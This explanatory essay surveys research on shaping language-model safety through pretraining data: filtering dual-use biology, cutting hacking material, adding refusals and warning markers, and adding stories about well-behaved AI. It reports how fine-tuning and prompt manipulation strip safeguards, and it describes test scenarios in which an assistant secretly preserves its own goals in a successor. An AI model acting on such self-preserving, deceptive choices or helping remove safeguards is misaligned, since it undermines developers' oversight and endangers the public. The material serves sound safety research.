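In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote short hateful phrases and used a language model to measure how likely each phrase was to follow each document in a corpus. They removed the documents that made the phrases most likely and trained new models on the rest. These models were less likely to write harmful text and did only slightly worse on standard tests. Unlike a word list, the method can catch a hateful page that contains no slurs.

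In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept the bad text but put a marker for "good" or "bad" before each passage, based on an automatic score. They then asked for good text when they used the model. CTRL's control codes work in the same way, but mark the text's source instead of its quality. According to *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), Korbak and Shi's method produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did in models with about 100 million parameters. The result was promising, but GPT-3 had more than 1,000 times as many parameters, so it remained unclear whether the method would work as well in much larger models.

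### A filter for dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep one narrow subject out of a model: biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter has two stages:

1. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extracted key terms such as "pathogen" from 24,453 scientific documents on dual-use biology. A program then searched the training corpus for these terms and kept every document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
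2. A small classifier read the remaining 8%. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell dual-use biology from ordinary biology and other text. It removed a document only if its score exceeded a threshold.

Because the classifier processes so little text, it used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole process took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. For this one subject, the computation required is not much of a reason to avoid filtering.

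The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the first 500 billion tokens, both of the main filtered models used only the keyword search, which removed all of the 8% of text it flagged, including useful pages. Only one of them used the classifier, and only for the last 50 billion tokens, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

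The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-choice questions on subjects such as virology and gene editing. The questions are harmless in themselves, but experts designed them to indicate whether a model has knowledge that matters for weapons. A model can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers also reported results without the 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the choices alone.

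| Questions | Unfiltered | Keyword search only | Classifier in the last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Without the guessable ones | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

A model that knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest would score

$$s=k+\frac{1-k}{4}$$

In the second row, 43.2% corresponds to a *k* of 24%, and 33.9% to a *k* of 12%. By this rough measure, filtering removed half of what the unfiltered model knew. Some of what remained may not be knowledge, because a model can use hints in the wording to rule out wrong choices. In another version of the test, the researchers hid the choices and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer on its own. The filtered models did about as well as chance, while the unfiltered model scored 36.3%.

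Filtering did little harm to the model's other abilities. The model with the gentler filter scored 44.7% on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered model. The filtered model did slightly better on three tests of common sense and reading. The researchers caution that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests don't detect.

### Retraining the filtered models

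The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this is more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards can withstand.

The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that teaches a model to scramble its internal state when it processes harmful text. The contrast was even clearer with harmless training data, since further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores in dual-use biology. This fits Jain and colleagues' "wrapper" experiments, in which models recovered a hidden ability faster than other models learned it from scratch.

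Still, 10,000 steps isn't much computation. The longest runs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can afford that can probably afford more. The researchers think good data would be harder to obtain than computing time. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a dataset with truly dangerous content would require rarer expertise. The need for such data might stop an amateur, but presumably not a government weapons programme.

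Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models could answer questions about it. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made this much harder, but no combination of defences withstood every attack they tried. This weakness may matter little in practice, because anyone who has the right paper can read it without a model.

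This weakness could even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could connect the model to a library of dual-use papers for vetted scientists and leave the library out for everyone else. Classifiers would then have less to block, because the model itself would contain little information about the subject.

The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dual-use documents with errors and added the results to the last phase of training. This slowed relearning slightly on one test but often raised scores on the others. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology made the model better at guessing answers from their wording.

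### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Much of the biology in these tests consists of facts found in a small share of documents. Hacking relies more on general programming skill, which no developer wants to remove.

In October 2026, Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to the open-weight Kimi K3. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before publishing the weights. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes the company's aim not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

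| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Without the cuts, the upgrade would have raised K3's score by 57 percentage points, and the cuts prevented only about a sixth of that increase.

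AsiaOne reports that Moonshot removed the material from "the training corpus" and from its reinforcement learning tasks. The first phrase sounds like pretraining, but Moonshot's Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3". Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, likewise concludes that the two models share a base and differ mainly in post-training. If so, Moonshot could not have changed what the base model had already learned from K3's pretraining, so it is fairly safe to infer that the cuts applied to data for later training.

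The case is therefore weak evidence about filtering in pretraining, though it may be better evidence about how well any filter can work against hacking. The released model improved enormously on K3 even though Moonshot had removed the material most directly about attacks, so training on ordinary coding and other tasks probably supplied much of the skill. Filtering during pretraining might do more, but it would face a similar problem, because a developer who removed every guide to writing exploits would still have to teach the model how software works.

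### Rewriting harmful text

A filter aimed at behaviour has a different task from one aimed at a subject. The developer wants a model that declines a harmful request, and deleting text provides no examples of declining. Maini and colleagues therefore combined filtering with new text. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture made as follows:

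- They left text with a score of 0 unchanged.
- A language model rewrote text with scores from 1 to 3 to put it in context. In one example, it turned the caption of a lynching postcard into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
- Text with a score of 4 or 5 became the starting point for two kinds of new document. In one, an assistant politely declines a harmful request, and in the other, an essay explains why such a request is wrong.
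- In unsafe passages, they inserted a special warning marker at random points.

The marker also allows control during generation, through a method called SafeBeam. At each step, SafeBeam considers several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the marker, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

The paper's main result is a fall in successful attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. The researchers gave every model ordinary safety tuning, fine-tuned it on harmless school mathematics, and only then counted how often it complied with harmful requests. The result therefore measures how well safety survives the kind of harmless tuning a customer might do.

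| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral essays added | 20.0% |
| With warning markers added | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the result worse. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to deal with it. By their figures, the moral essays brought the smallest of the four improvements, at 5.1 points, although they write that this gain was the largest.

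The markers helped most, and they apparently have to be present from pretraining. When the researchers introduced them only during fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded. The model trained with rewritten text, refusals and essays averaged 42.9% on nine standard tests, compared with 42.8% for the unfiltered model, although its mathematics score was lower (4.7% compared with 7.0%). The evidence on over-refusal is less clear, because the paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness but its results section reports none on 300 harmless but suspicious-looking requests.

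O'Brien and colleagues had less success with these models. In an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, they tested the unfiltered model and one trained on filtered text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain for harmful answers and substantially easier to manipulate through the prompt. This agrees with Maini and colleagues' own finding that filtering alone does not help.

SafeLM, the complete version with rewritten text, also did poorly in later tests. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues retrained it on harmful examples, and it then complied with more than 75% of harmful requests. With SafeBeam switched on, it still complied with more than 60%. The full recipe seems to protect a model fairly well against accidental damage from a harmless dataset, but not against someone deliberately trying to remove its safeguards.

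### Why safe text may not be enough

*Beyond Safe Data* also raises a more general objection to filtering, that a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. Luccioni and Viviano raised this possibility in 2021. To test it, Li and colleagues built an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. A model is allowed to say that a drug causes heart failure, since patients ask about side effects, but it must not tell someone which drug to use to cause it.

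The researchers pretrained small, 135-million-parameter models on different versions of the text and then safety-tuned each one. They tested each finished model with an attack, and tested it again after harmless fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Harmful answers under attack | Harmful answers after harmless tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful instructions rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
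| Every mention of a harmful effect removed | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| Harmful instructions removed, safety judgements added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The models in the first row had never read an instruction for causing harm, but they learned from descriptions of side effects to work backward from an effect to its cause. Removing the side effects from the training data as well prevented this, but reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. A real developer would face the same choice with pharmacology textbooks, though getting from a fact to a weapon usually takes many more steps than it did here.

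The last row shows the researchers' own method, in which a small classifier inserts a safety judgement after each segment of up to about 100 words. If the judgement is "unsafe", the text ends there, so the model learns to stop as well as to recognise the problem. SafeLM's markers instead appear at random points and may come before the passage they refer to.

The researchers also tried the method on real text, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens. The model recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers when it practised the judgements in both pretraining and post-training, compared with 80.4% when it practised them only in post-training. It also flagged slightly more safe answers by mistake, and the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that were correct fell from 97.8% to 94.9%.

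This protection relies on the developer keeping control of the model. In the main tests, the developer mixed a few of its own examples into each customer's data and prompted the model to begin with a judgement. Without these precautions, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 20.8% after harmless tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful tuning. The method is therefore much weaker for an open-weight model than filtering was for biology.

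### Stories about well-behaved AI

A corpus also contains much writing about AI, from research papers on deceptive models to science fiction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model trained on text about badly behaved AI systems learns to behave badly too.

They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added. These documents described AI systems behaving badly for the third version and well for the fourth, and took many forms, including news articles, lectures and film plots.

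The test had 4,174 questions, each addressing the model as an AI assistant in a difficult situation and offering two options. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. For each question drawn from an article, the researchers generated thousands of synthetic documents, but they generated none for the textbook questions.

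| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The low figure on the textbook questions suggests that the model had not simply memorised answers to particular situations, though the two sets of questions are very similar in style.

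A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned option 50% of the time. The ordinary model picked it 45% of the time, so it may have had no strong preference, and its result is weak evidence that web text had made it prefer bad behaviour. The 9% rate is a clear preference for the aligned option, but only in a choice between two written options. A model that picks the honest option on a test might still deceive someone during a long task, and the models were too small for the researchers to test that properly.

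The effect survived post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, then tested them with a system prompt instructing them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. This fits the idea that tuned models are "elastic" and keep some tendency towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

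However, the comparison is a little unfair to post-training. The safety examples used in post-training mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test covered deception and power. Post-training on examples about those topics might have closed more of the gap.

The timing of the new text made little difference. In another comparison, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when the researchers had added the good examples throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when they had added them only in an extra final stage that made up less than 1% of the training. A developer could therefore try this on an existing base model without repeating pretraining. The result also means that the benefit does not depend on early training data, so the distinction between this method and post-training is quite small.

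Average performance on seven ability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the text was added throughout training, and to 47% when it was added late. The score on one test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55%. The good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that fine-tuning on insecure code can cause.

Surprisingly, the model pretrained on extra stories about badly behaved AI ended up better behaved after post-training than the one pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that including more examples of a behaviour in pretraining may make it easier to target in post-training.

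### Toxic text that makes detoxification easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, had already found something similar with toxic language. They pretrained models with about a billion parameters on C4, the cleaned web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25%.

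Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A network represents many more features than its internal state has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. The researchers measure this overlap, which they call entanglement, as

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of feature *i*. The greater the overlap, the more side effects steering has. In a toy network, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. A model that reads more toxic text might therefore form a more distinct idea of toxicity, which later measures can suppress with fewer side effects.

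The table compares the clean model with one whose pretraining text was 10% toxic. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher loss on ordinary web text means more damage to the model.

| Later treatment | Toxicity, clean model | Toxicity, 10% toxic text | Loss, clean model | Loss, 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
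| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model pretrained with toxic text was more toxic at first but less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering gave the most impressive result because it barely increased loss. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity but raised loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which makes perplexity about 84% higher. Supervised fine-tuning showed only a small benefit. With steering, the advantage peaked at about 10% toxic text and shrank beyond that.

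The right amount of toxic data could be quite different for a large commercial model, and the researchers recommend finding it by experiment. Publishing a model's weights adds a risk they do not discuss, because a user who leaves out the prompt or the steering gets a model that is more toxic than one trained on clean text. A developer that runs its own service might reasonably accept this tradeoff, but one that publishes its weights has less reason to.

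These results help explain an earlier finding by Longpre and colleagues (2023) that removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. A classifier has to learn what harmful text looks like to detect it, and a model may have to learn the same thing to avoid writing it.

### Knowledge and dispositions

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the findings. Precise knowledge, such as how a particular virus spreads, comes from a small set of documents, and a model that never reads them can't easily reconstruct it. A disposition, such as a willingness to insult people or to attempt any request, doesn't depend on precise information, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. Removing the worst examples therefore doesn't remove the disposition, and may deprive the model of a chance to learn what to avoid.

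This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the main contrast well. Filtering out dual-use biology left models lastingly ignorant of it, while filtering out harmful text in general left models no safer or made them slightly worse. However, the biology experiments tested knowledge in models with 6.9 billion parameters, while the harmful-text experiments tested behavior in models with 1.7 billion. None of these studies applied both filters to the same model.

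There are exceptions on each side. Removing discussion of AI did shift a disposition, from 45% to 31%, although adding good examples shifted it much further. Some knowledge is also hard to keep out. The invented drugs show how a model can derive a harmful fact from harmless ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's score suggests that hacking skill can develop from ordinary programming. Filtering seems best suited to narrow, factual subjects of little use to most people, which describes some parts of biology better than most of computer security.

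The premise that nobody can fix problems in the pretraining data is too strong as a general claim, because it is false for at least one dangerous subject, where the fix had only modest drawbacks. The premise holds up better for dispositions, mainly because deleting text is the wrong way to change them. The experiments that improved behaviour added text, which is closer to what post-training already does.

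### Whether a better corpus replaces post-training

None of these projects removes the need for post-training. The filtered biology models had no formal instruction tuning, because the researchers only needed them to answer test questions. They would make poor assistants, and nothing in their training would particularly lead them to refuse requests on subjects that were not filtered out.

Safety Pretraining comes closest to producing a base model that is safe by itself. Before any tuning, its model completed 11% of harmful prompts, compared with 44% for the standard one. That rate is still far too high for public use, and ordinary safety tuning brought both models close to zero. The better corpus helped mainly after further tuning had weakened the safeguards. The method of adding safety judgements likewise needs post-training in the same format before a model that has learned to judge text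 will refuse requests. Adding 4chan text helps only when the model receives later treatment, and makes the model worse without it.

Some leading developers already filter harmful content from their pretraining data. But when *Deep Ignorance* appeared in 2025, none had published precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a commercial model's safety comes from its pretraining data.

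Developers would have a practical reason to keep later controls even if filtering worked perfectly. A company can retrain a classifier for a new threat in weeks, but changing the filter helps only with models it has not yet trained. Each of Tice and colleagues' small models took about 20,000 hours of graphics processor time, and a leading commercial model takes far more, so few companies would start again to remove something the filter had missed.
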